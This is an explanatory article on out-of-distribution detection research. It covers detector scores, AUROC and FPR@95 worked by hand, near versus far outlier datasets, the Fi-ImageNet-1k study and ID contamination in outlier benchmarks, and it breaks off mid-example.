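# How the choice of outlier datasets shapes conclusions in out-of-distribution detection research

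## What does an out-of-distribution benchmark measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input is unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. An image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks, still returns one of those ten labels when given a photograph of an apple. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and decides whether the input is in-distribution (ID) or an outlier. The label is useful only if the input is ID. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes how a system that detects an outlier can switch to a cautious fallback or hand the case to a person, which matters most in areas like self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

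An input can differ from the ID data in two basic ways. A semantic shift changes what the input shows, as when it belongs to a class that was absent from the training data. A covariate shift changes the input's style, source or quality but not its correct label, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$, and covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the labels stay the same. It adds that a change in $P(Y)$ also changes $P(X)$, because inputs from new classes look different. Most researchers want the detector to catch semantic shift and the classifier to cope with covariate shift, but there may be good reason for a medical classifier, for example, to reject any image that departs from its training data, whatever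 the label.

### Why a classifier can be sure of something it has never seen

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ into probabilities:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so an ordinary classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, which the exponential magnifies. With ten classes, a logit that exceeds each of the other nine by 5 gives a probability of 94%. The apple can therefore get a high probability of being a bird even if it resembles a bird only somewhat more than it resembles the other nine classes.

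Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how confident a classifier is on inputs unlike its training data. They trained it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its average confidence in its predicted digit was 91% on random noise and 92% on printed characters from various typefaces.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks become highly confident on almost any input if it is scaled up far enough. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. As the input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually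 enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. The logits then change at constant rates, one class's logit pulls ahead of the others without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 100%. Besides the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part in a region, the proof requires unbounded inputs. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so Hein and colleagues note that the result does not apply directly to images. For images, the evidence comes from experiments like the one with noise.

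### From an input to a score, and from a score to a decision

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that outliers tend to get lower confidence than ID inputs, even when both get high confidence. A detector that relies on confidence can therefore still work when noise gets 91%, because it only needs the two groups to differ. The modern line of work starts with their paper, which they presented at a conference in 2017. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to that year, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining it. The idea that a classifier might decline to answer is much older.

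A detector consists of a scoring function $S(x)$, which gives each input a number, and a threshold $\lambda$, which turns that number into a decision. Here a higher score means the input is more like the ID data, so the detector flags $x$ as OOD when $S(x) < \lambda$. Five scores come up often.

The baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which treats an input as suspect when the classifier is unsure of its own favourite class:

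$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p(y=k \mid x)$$

MSP runs into trouble when many classes look alike. Suppose two breeds of dog are hard to tell apart and a photograph gives both a logit of 15, far above everything else. The probability splits down the middle, MSP falls to 0.5, and the detector may flag a perfectly familiar dog. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed skipping the softmax and using the maximum logit, which stays high as long as some class matches the input strongly:

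$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, pool all the logits instead. Their energy is low when the classes together respond strongly to the input, so its negative serves as the score:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x)$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1, which makes the negative energy a smooth version of the maximum logit that exceeds it by at most $\log K$. The logarithm of MSP, the baseline score, equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy. Adding the same constant to every logit raises both of these terms equally, so MSP does not change. For example, with three classes, logits of 12, 5 and 4 give an MSP of 0.999, and so do logits of 8, 1 and 0, but the negative energies are about 12 and 8. Liu and colleagues show a real pair from a classifier for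 CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier gave a CIFAR-10 test image a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Both scores are still in use, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, compares them.

The remaining two scores ignore the logits and look at the features $h(x)$, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance. They compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each ID class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, and then take

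$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the (negative, squared) distance to the nearest class average, in units that make a step count for less in directions where ID features vary a lot anyway. The formula suits classes whose features form bell-shaped clouds of a common shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on their own network, and the features failed the test. Their alternative drops it. They scale every feature vector to length one, writing $z$ for the result, and measure how far the input lies from its $k$-th nearest neighbour $z_{(k)}$ among the training data:

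$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

An input counts as familiar if at least $k$ training examples lie close to it. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes.

Setting the threshold requires no outliers. The usual method is to score a batch of ID data and choose $\lambda$ so that 95% of it passes, which fixes the false alarm rate on ID data at about 5%. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the same method for nearest-neighbour distances, where the distances of the reference data are sorted and cut at the chosen error rate. But researchers need outlier data to estimate how many outliers would also pass.

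### AUROC and FPR@95 by hand

Suppose a tester runs an MSP detector on five ID images and five outliers. The ID images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60. The outliers score 0.95, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.30.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier gets a more outlying score than a random ID input. With five of each, AUROC is the fraction of the 25 pairs in which the ID image scores higher, with a tie counting as half.

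| Outlier's score | ID images that score higher | Accepted at a threshold of 0.60? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | yes |
| 0.70 | 4 | yes |
| 0.55 | 5 | no |
| 0.45 | 5 | no |
| 0.30 | 5 | no |

The total is 21 of 25, so the AUROC is 0.84. A detector that guessed would get 0.5, and a perfect one 1.

FPR@95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, which puts the threshold at 0.60. Two of the five outliers also pass this threshold, so FPR@95 is 40%.

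FPR@95 depends heavily on the few least typical ID inputs, whereas AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. If the weakest ID image had scored 0.75 instead of 0.60, the threshold would rise and only one outlier would pass. FPR@95 would halve to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.84 to 0.88.

Now suppose we keep the same detector and ID images but replace the outlier that scored 0.95 with an easy one that scores 0.20. AUROC rises to 0.96 and FPR@95 drops to 20%, although the detector is no better.

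Papers also disagree about which class is "positive", which changes what FPR@95 means. The definition above treats ID inputs as positive, so a false positive is an outlier accepted as ID. Liu, Lee and Sun and their colleagues all use this definition. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the outliers. In the example, catching all five outliers means flagging everything that scores 0.95 or less, including three of the five ID images, so the same ten scores give an FPR@95 of 60% instead of 40%.

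*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem and renames the second quantity FNR@95 to distinguish it from the first. Few other papers are as careful. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a public benchmark, counts ID inputs as positive, while its next version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts outliers as positive. This choice doesn't affect AUROC because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged. From here on, FPR@95 means the share of outliers accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted.

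### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark suite consists of an ID dataset, split into a training set for the classifier and a held-out test set, and usually several outlier test sets. According to Yang, Wang and colleagues, the common practice is to take one whole dataset as ID and use other datasets with no overlapping categories as outliers.

The CIFAR-10 suite in *OpenOOD v1.5* is typical. The classifier trains on 50,000 images, and 9,000 test images supply the ID scores. Six other datasets supply the outliers: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects), MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (photographs of scenes). Zhang and colleagues sort the six into near-OOD and far-OOD groups by how closely they resemble CIFAR-10.

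Many detectors also have settings to tune, such as $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score, and some methods train on sample outliers, a technique called outlier exposure. Both tuning and training need outliers that are separate from the test outliers. For tuning, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that do not appear in the outlier test sets. For training, they keep another collection of outliers that also shares no categories with those test sets. They keep the outliers separate because earlier papers had often tuned on the test outliers.

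The last step is averaging. Testers compute AUROC and FPR@95 separately for each outlier dataset, then usually report the plain mean, which tends to be the number that readers remember. The mean can hide large differences between datasets. Sun and colleagues tested several detectors on one CIFAR-10 classifier with five outlier datasets. The Mahalanobis and energy scores had nearly equal average FPR@95, at 37.9% and 38.0%. On SVHN, however, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 9% of the outliers and the energy detector 54%, while on Places365 the figures were 84% and 43%. Someone who expects house numbers should therefore choose a different detector from someone who expects street scenes, even though the averages are almost the same.

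The mean also depends on which datasets it includes. Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP on six outlier datasets, but two of them, LSUN-Crop and LSUN-Resize, are versions of the same collection of scene photographs, so LSUN makes up a third of the average. Over all six datasets, the mean AUROC is 90.9% for MSP and 91.9% for energy. Without the two LSUN sets, the means are 89.6% and 89.7%, and energy's advantage nearly disappears. On FPR@95, energy still leads by 15 points without the LSUN sets, compared with 18 points over all six.

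### A sample of everything else

In an ordinary accuracy test, the test images come from the same source as the training images, so accuracy on them estimates accuracy on further images from that source. More test images make the estimate more precise.

The outlier half of a benchmark has no such source. AUROC refers to "a random outlier" without specifying the distribution it is drawn from. Outliers to a ten-class photograph classifier include apples, X-rays, tax forms, static and photographs of things not yet invented. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early follow-up to the MSP baseline, remarks that the possible outliers "can be infinitely many". The bigger problem is that nobody has agreed on how often each kind should appear, and without those frequencies there is no distribution to draw a fair sample from.

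A formal definition does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier work lacked one and supplied their own. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has practically none. This is a sensible test of whether a dataset qualifies, but house numbers, textures and any mixture of the two all pass it, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

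In practice, researchers use a few available datasets to represent everything outside the training distribution. *A Unified Survey* reports that when this practice began, work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel made testing much easier by reusing public datasets as outliers. Even in their first results, the choice of outliers mattered, with the AUROC of their digit classifier ranging from 85% against typeface characters to 99% against one kind of random noise.

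Suppose we draw outliers by choosing one of six datasets with equal probability, then choosing a random image from it. The mean FPR@95 over the six datasets equals the share of these outliers that a detector accepts, because the threshold depends only on ID data. Likewise, the mean AUROC equals the AUROC on this mixture. A benchmark average is therefore a valid measure of how well a detector separates one ID dataset from this mixture. Whether the result carries over to any other distribution of outliers is an empirical question, and testing on more images from the same datasets won't settle it.

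A detector used as a safety monitor is needed largely for inputs its builders did not foresee, which are the inputs a benchmark is least likely to contain. An operator who sees a high average benchmark score and assumes the detector will catch other kinds of outliers equally well may therefore trust it most in situations where nobody has tested it.

Some researchers think the task itself needs narrowing. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that OOD benchmarks do not specify which kind of shift they are meant to capture or how it relates to a real situation, and proposes treating semantic and covariate shift as separate axes. Images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 on both axes, so a good score against them does not show which difference the detector responded to. Tajwar and colleagues found that no detector they tried performed best on all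 their pairs of datasets. They suggest that the general problem may be too broad, and that researchers would do better to look for more specific settings in which a method performs consistently.

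## What makes an outlier dataset near or far, and how much does that move the score?

Researchers usually sort outlier datasets into near-OOD, which closely resemble the ID data, and far-OOD, which clearly differ from it. Reporting the two groups separately prevents good results on easy outliers from hiding poor results on hard ones. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure resemblance, and a dataset that is near in one paper can be far in another.

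### Four definitions

Zhang and colleagues cite Ahmed and Courville's *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) for the distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD, although the paper uses neither term. Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should react only to a change in meaning, and that the task determines what counts as one. A kitchen with a bed in it is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that recognises objects should simply recognise the bed. The outliers worth testing on therefore come from the same source as the ID data and differ from it only in class.

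Ahmed and Courville create outliers by holding out one class of a dataset. They train a classifier on the remaining classes and test whether a detector flags the held-out one. They repeat this for every class because a single split can favour a detector by accident. For example, most photos of ringneck snakes show them in someone's hand, so a detector could flag that species because of the hand.

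The scores here are average precision, the share of flagged images that are outliers, averaged over thresholds. Chance level equals the share of outliers in the test set, which is 10% when one of CIFAR-10's ten classes is held out of training as the outlier. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) averaged 35%, ranging from 49% for deer to 14% for automobiles. Automobiles may have scored so low because trucks were still among the known classes.

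Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the choice of outlier dataset subjective and try to put a number on resemblance. For them, near-OOD means that the two distributions are meaningfully similar, and far-OOD means that they are unrelated. Their measure, confusion log probability (CLP), starts with $N$ classifiers trained on the ID classes and the outlier classes together, so that every outlier class has a label of its own. For an image $x$, the average probability of class $k$ is

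$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p^{\,j}(\hat{y}=k \mid x)$$

The next step is to run the classifiers on test images from the outlier dataset $D_{\text{out}}$ and add up the probability that still goes to the ID classes $C_{\text{in}}$:

$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{out}}}\;\sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

A CLP closer to zero means nearer outliers. CLP is about −2.3 if the ID classes receive 10% of the probability on average, and about −6.9 if they receive 0.1%.

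CLP also works for single classes. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, leopards are near because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs, whereas oranges and oak trees are far. All three are CIFAR-100 classes, so by this measure CIFAR-100 mixes near and far outliers. But CLP requires labelled outliers and a new set of classifiers for every pair of datasets. It also doesn't separate content from style, since the classifiers can use any visible difference to tell the two datasets apart.

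In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues classified outlier datasets as near or far by the type of shift. Their near-OOD datasets have only a semantic shift from the ID data, while their far-OOD datasets also have an obvious covariate shift. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they count Fashion-MNIST as near-OOD because its background style is similar, even though its images show clothes and shoes.

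*FlowCon* (2024), which introduces a detector of that name, uses the labels in the opposite way. Far-OOD pairs have only a semantic shift, and near-OOD pairs have both kinds of shift. The paper classes CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as a mixture. Near-OOD scores from FlowCon and OpenOOD therefore measure performance on different kinds of outlier.

OpenOOD v1.5 separates near from far outlier datasets in two ways. For the CIFAR suites, it goes by content. The near-OOD images show specific objects, as CIFAR's own images do, while the far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes and also differ from CIFAR in low-level statistics such as colour and contrast. Zhang and colleagues considered ImageNet's 1,000 classes too diverse for this approach, so they grouped its outlier datasets by how well detectors performed on them.

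| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Basis for the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | content |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | content |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | detectors' results |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | detectors' results |

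ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO is a smaller set that its makers checked by hand. Zhang and colleagues considered holding out classes, as Ahmed and Courville recommend, but objected that this leaves fewer ID and OOD classes and makes the test less like a real application. They prefer to include a near-OOD dataset from the same source as the ID data, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both come from the Tiny Images collection.

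Researchers still use these groups. *RankOOD* (2025) reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately and includes the same near-OOD figures for MSP.

### A gap that is partly built in

On ImageNet-1K, MSP has an AUROC of 76.0% on the near group and 85.2% on the far group, while the energy score has 75.9% and 89.5%. Zhang and colleagues take such gaps to mean that the two groups differ in difficulty.

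The ImageNet results cannot show that outliers are harder to detect *because* they resemble ImageNet more closely, since the outlier datasets were grouped by difficulty in the first place. Similarly, if a teacher takes the half of the exam questions that pupils most often got wrong and labels them "advanced", pupils will have done worse on the advanced questions whether or not those questions cover more advanced material.

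The gap is only partly circular. These datasets each contain thousands of images, so the differences between them are unlikely to be due to chance. If a detector that wasn't used to sort the datasets shows the same gap, that is evidence that difficulty carries over from one detector to another.

Whether a dataset counts as near or far depends heavily on the criterion, as the change between versions of OpenOOD shows. In the original version, Yang and colleagues put only Textures, MNIST and SVHN in the far group for ImageNet. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were also in the suite, but they were moved to the far group only in v1.5.

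Zhang and colleagues found that near-OOD scores on ImageNet-1K have improved more slowly than far-OOD scores. Some of this difference may come from selection, because datasets were classed as near when existing detectors did badly on them.

### When the far group is harder

The CIFAR groups avoid this circularity, so they are a fairer test of whether near outliers are harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, near outliers are harder for MSP, as expected, with an AUROC of 88.03% on the near group and 90.73% on the far group. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the order reverses, and MSP scores 80.27% on the near group and 77.76% on the far group.

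The difference is small but probably not noise, since Zhang and colleagues trained each classifier three times and the standard deviations were 0.11 and 0.44 points. Yang and colleagues had already found almost the same result in the first OpenOOD, with 80.1% and 77.6%, though their far group contained Fashion-MNIST instead of house numbers.

Both v1.5 suites use the same four far datasets. Only the ID data and the classifier differ, and MSP's score on these datasets is 13 points lower with CIFAR-100 than with CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-100 classifier is right on only 77% of its test images, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10, so it is often unsure about ID images too. That would lower both the near and far scores, but it doesn't explain why the far score fell further.

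The effect depends on the detector as well. On CIFAR-100, the energy score also does slightly worse on the far group than on the near group (79.8% against 80.9%), and outlier exposure does much worse (81.4% against 88.3%), but the Mahalanobis distance does better (69.4% against 58.7%). Near and far are therefore reasonable descriptions of the images but a poor guide to how hard they are for a particular detector.

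### Outliers from inside ImageNet

Near-OOD datasets for ImageNet usually come from other sources, so a detector may be able to spot the outliers by differences in style or image quality. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by looking for outliers in the ImageNet-1K validation set. Some of the set's 50,000 images have wrong labels, and some of those show things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes.

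They started from ReImageNet, a recent project that had reannotated the whole ImageNet validation set. It left 2,597 images without a class, of which its annotators had marked 474 as showing no ImageNet class and 2,123 as uncertain.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then checked all 2,597 in three stages:

1. Two annotators judged each image separately as OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call it OOD, an annotator had to name the object and find nothing from any ImageNet class elsewhere in the picture.
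2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them and all three reviewed the image together. Without full agreement, it counted as ambiguous.

The annotators had five kinds of evidence for each image: a description by the language model GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often confused with the original class.

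There were 655 outliers, 962 images that belonged to an ImageNet class, and 980 ambiguous ones. The 655 cover 522 concepts. A little over half of the outliers are close relatives of the class in their original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel. Others are stranger, like a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

For the main test, Rozumnyi and colleagues combined 21 detectors with eight supervised backbones, the networks that supply the logits and features. The backbones ranged from an ordinary ResNet50 to DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters. The ID data were the other 48,365 validation images, without the ambiguous ones. The best combination, DINOv3-7B with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, had an FPR@95 of 64.4%, so it accepted almost two thirds of the outliers. A further 22 classifiers did no better.

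### The 51% floor and the factor of 3.8

The abstract of *Fi-ImageNet-1k* gives a different figure, stating that no combination of classifier and detector got below 51%. The lower number comes from vision-language models, which compare an image with written labels and can therefore recognise classes without training on ImageNet's labels. One way to use them for OOD detection is to add "negative" labels for things outside the ID classes. Each label gets a number for how well it matches image $x$. If these numbers add up to $m_{\text{ID}}(x)$ over the ID labels and to $m_{\text{neg}}(x)$ over the negative ones, the score is the ID labels' share of the total:

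$$S_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{m_{\text{ID}}(x)}{m_{\text{ID}}(x) + m_{\text{neg}}(x)}$$

The best model, SigLIP2-g, had an FPR@95 of 71.8% without negative labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues then asked GPT-5.4 for 20 lookalikes of every ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 negative labels and lowered the figure to 51.3%. Adding labels from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, lowered it to 51.2%, which the abstract reports as the floor. This is the best result in the study for any method that could work in practice, compared with 64.4% for the best supervised classifier.

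Neither number is a limit set by the images. Given the correct names of the 522 outlier concepts as negative labels, SigLIP2-g accepted only 6.0% of the outliers. No operator could do this, because it requires knowing the outliers in advance, but the result shows that the model can detect the relevant differences when given the right names.

The abstract also describes the dataset as 3.8 times more challenging than NINCO for state-of-the-art supervised detection. This number is the ratio of two FPR@95 values for one backbone, EVA02-L, and the other backbones give quite different ratios. Each figure below is for whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that dataset.

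| Backbone | FPR@95 on NINCO | FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1K | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 59.4% | 80.2% | 1.4 |
| SwinV2-B | 32.0% | 73.3% | 2.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 29.3% | 68.7% | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 26.3% | 69.2% | 2.6 |
| ViT-B | 24.2% | 69.0% | 2.9 |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 64.4% | 3.6 |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 65.0% | 3.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 17.0% | 67.8% | 4.0 |

The ratio varies mostly because better backbones help much more on NINCO than on Fi-ImageNet-1K, the other near-OOD dataset. Replacing ResNet50 with EVA02-L cuts FPR@95 by 42 points on NINCO but only 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1K.

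Which dataset is harder can also depend on the metric. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared their dataset, Fi-ImageNet-1K, with 14 others, of which IN1k-OOD was the hardest by FPR@95. With EVA02-L, the best FPR@95 is 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1K and 48.2% on IN1k-OOD, so Fi-ImageNet-1K is much harder by this metric. By AUROC, however, IN1k-OOD is slightly harder, at 83.3% against 84.2%.

These 655 images are also more confusing than typical near-OOD data, since they were in ImageNet only because people had mistaken them for one of its classes. ImageNet's training images have label errors too. If a classifier was trained on tayras labelled as weasels, some of the difficulty of detecting tayras would come from those bad labels rather than from the resemblance between the two animals.

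### How much the dataset matters

With EVA02-L and the best detector for each dataset, FPR@95 ranges from 1.2% on iNaturalist's plants to 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1K, a difference of 64 points. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, the 21 detectors used with EVA02-L differ by only 22 points, from 65.0% to 87.2%.

Estimating FPR@95 from only 655 images gives a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. This comes from the formula for a proportion at a fixed threshold, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, with $p = 0.65$ and $n = 655$. Rozumnyi and colleagues also measured the sampling error by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the 14 other datasets. The average standard deviation was between 1.39 and 1.80 points, depending on the backbone.

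The spread between datasets was 12.7 to 16.4 points, or 7 to 11 times as large as the sampling error. This appears to be a standard deviation, because the full range is much wider. For EVA02-L, scores on the 14 datasets run from 1.2% to 48.2%. Larger test sets would reduce only the sampling error, not the spread between datasets.

### Are easy outliers still worth testing?

Part of the case for near-OOD tests is that easy datasets stop being informative. Yang and colleagues note that scores on some benchmarks already exceed 99%, and that going from 99.2% to 99.4% is no longer a valuable improvement. A very simple detector may also score highly on an easy dataset. Ahmed and Courville built one that models only the colours of individual pixels, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Its average precision was at least 96.8% on four of five common outlier datasets, but 11.2% on held-out CIFAR-10 classes,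 barely above the chance level of 10%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the drop, because chance is higher when a test contains more outliers, at about 50% if they are as numerous as the ID images.

Winkens and colleagues add that near outliers are more common in practice. In their example, a system that detects diseases will often be used on patients with unusual combinations of them, while a completely broken sensor is rarer. This is plausible, but the example doesn't measure how common each kind is. Frequency also isn't all that matters, since a broken sensor could spoil every image from a machine until somebody notices.

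The case for far-OOD tests is that a detector that misses obvious outliers is unacceptable however well it does on subtle ones. Such failures do happen. Winkens and colleagues cite an earlier finding about generative models, which estimate how probable an image is. Models trained on CIFAR-10 often gave photographs of house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10's test images. In OpenOOD v1.5, a detector called RankFeat had an AUROC of 38% on the far group for ImageNet-200, well below chance, and 57% on the near group. Even Ahmed and Courville, who criticize the easy datasets, allow that these might serve as "very preliminary reliability certification".

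Far-OOD datasets work best as a minimum standard, where failing is strong evidence against a detector but passing is only weak evidence in its favor. Near-OOD datasets are more useful for comparing detectors that have met that standard.

Experiments with negative labels show that near-OOD results can't replace the far-OOD check. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, lookalike labels from GPT-5.4 gave an average FPR@95 of 58.6% across eight vision-language models, while WordNet labels chosen to be far from every ImageNet class gave 74.6%. On iNaturalist's plants, FPR@95 was 40.4% with the lookalikes and only 1.2% with the WordNet labels.

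## How many of the images labelled as outliers are not outliers?

Some outlier datasets are hard partly because many of their images are not outliers. In SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5, roughly four in ten images show something from ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. A detector that accepts one of these images is right, but the benchmark counts this as a mistake. The presence of ID content in a dataset of supposed outliers is called ID contamination.

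### An audit of eleven datasets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, measured contamination in eleven outlier datasets commonly used with ImageNet-1K. They checked 400 random images from each dataset by eye for objects from the 1,000 classes, including objects in the background, and left unclear images out of the count.

| Dataset | Contents | ID share | Standard error (points) |
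|---|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes from 50 categories | 59.5% | 2.5 |
| Species | 1,316 species of living things | 57.0% | 2.5 |
| SSB-easy | classes from ImageNet-21K | 53.4% | 2.5 |
| SSB-hard | classes from ImageNet-21K | 41.6% | 2.5 |
| COOD | classes from ImageNet-21K | 38.2% | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | classes from ImageNet-21K | 32.1% | 2.3 |
| 360OpenSetClasses | classes from an earlier ImageNet challenge | 26.9% | 2.2 |
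| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a classifier | 20.2% | 2.0 |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs, labelled OOD by people | 4.9% | 1.1 |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% | 0.8 |

ImageNet-21K is the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. The standard errors are $\sqrt{p(1-p)/400}$. The true share usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so for Places it is probably between 55% and 64%. A sample of 400 is too small to show whether Places or Species is worse, but both clearly differ from OpenImage-O.

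The unclear images add a similar amount of uncertainty. They were most common in Places, where they made up 6.7% of the sample. The ID share of Places would be about 56% if all of them were outliers and about 62% if none were.

### Overlapping classes and stray objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. Categorical contamination means a whole outlier class is the same as an ID class or belongs inside it. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet-1K has a "hay" class. Incidental contamination means the outlier class is acceptable but a particular image also contains an ID object, such as an airplane in a photograph labelled "sky".

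Categorical contamination is hard to avoid when the outliers come from ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K both take their classes from WordNet, which arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. The classes come from different levels of the tree, so an ImageNet-21K class can be a subtype of an ImageNet-1K class. For example, rainbow lorikeets are labelled as outliers in SSB although "lorikeet" is an ID class, and king vultures are labelled as outliers in ImageNet-1K-OOD although "vulture" is an ID class.

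Filtering by the WordNet tree also misses some ID images. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, but its photographs mostly show German shepherds. SSB's hard and easy halves are based on distances in the tree, and the easy half has the higher share of ID images.

In Textures, four of the 47 pattern classes have nearly the same names as ImageNet-1K classes: bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled. Other researchers had already removed these four for that reason, but the audit still found that 20.0% of the remaining images were ID, partly because photographs in the "striped" class often show zebras.

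Incidental contamination can penalise a classifier for correctly recognising an object. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a vision transformer (ViT) with a weaker network, ResNet-50, on a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. "Pole" is an ImageNet-1K class. The ViT recognised the pole with high confidence, so the MSP detector accepted the image as in-distribution and the benchmark recorded an error. ResNet-50 recognised nothing with high confidence, so its detector flagged the image as an outlier and the benchmark counted that as correct.

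In another photograph, a flying fox hangs in front of oranges. The ViT identified the oranges. ResNet-50 wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so it again scored better on the benchmark. Both detectors used the same MSP threshold of 38%, so the difference came from what the classifiers recognised.

### How contamination changes a score

Suppose a share $p$ of the outlier dataset is really ID content. A detector accepts a share $a$ of that content and a share $f$ of the true outliers. The benchmark treats every accepted image as an error, so

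$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

Only $f$ is a real error rate. Accepting more ID content is correct behaviour, but it raises the measured FPR.

Consider two hypothetical detectors on a dataset as contaminated as Places, with $p = 0.595$. The strong detector accepts 95% of the ID content and 20% of the true outliers. The weak one accepts only 60% of the ID content and 30% of the true outliers, so it is worse on both counts. Their measured scores are

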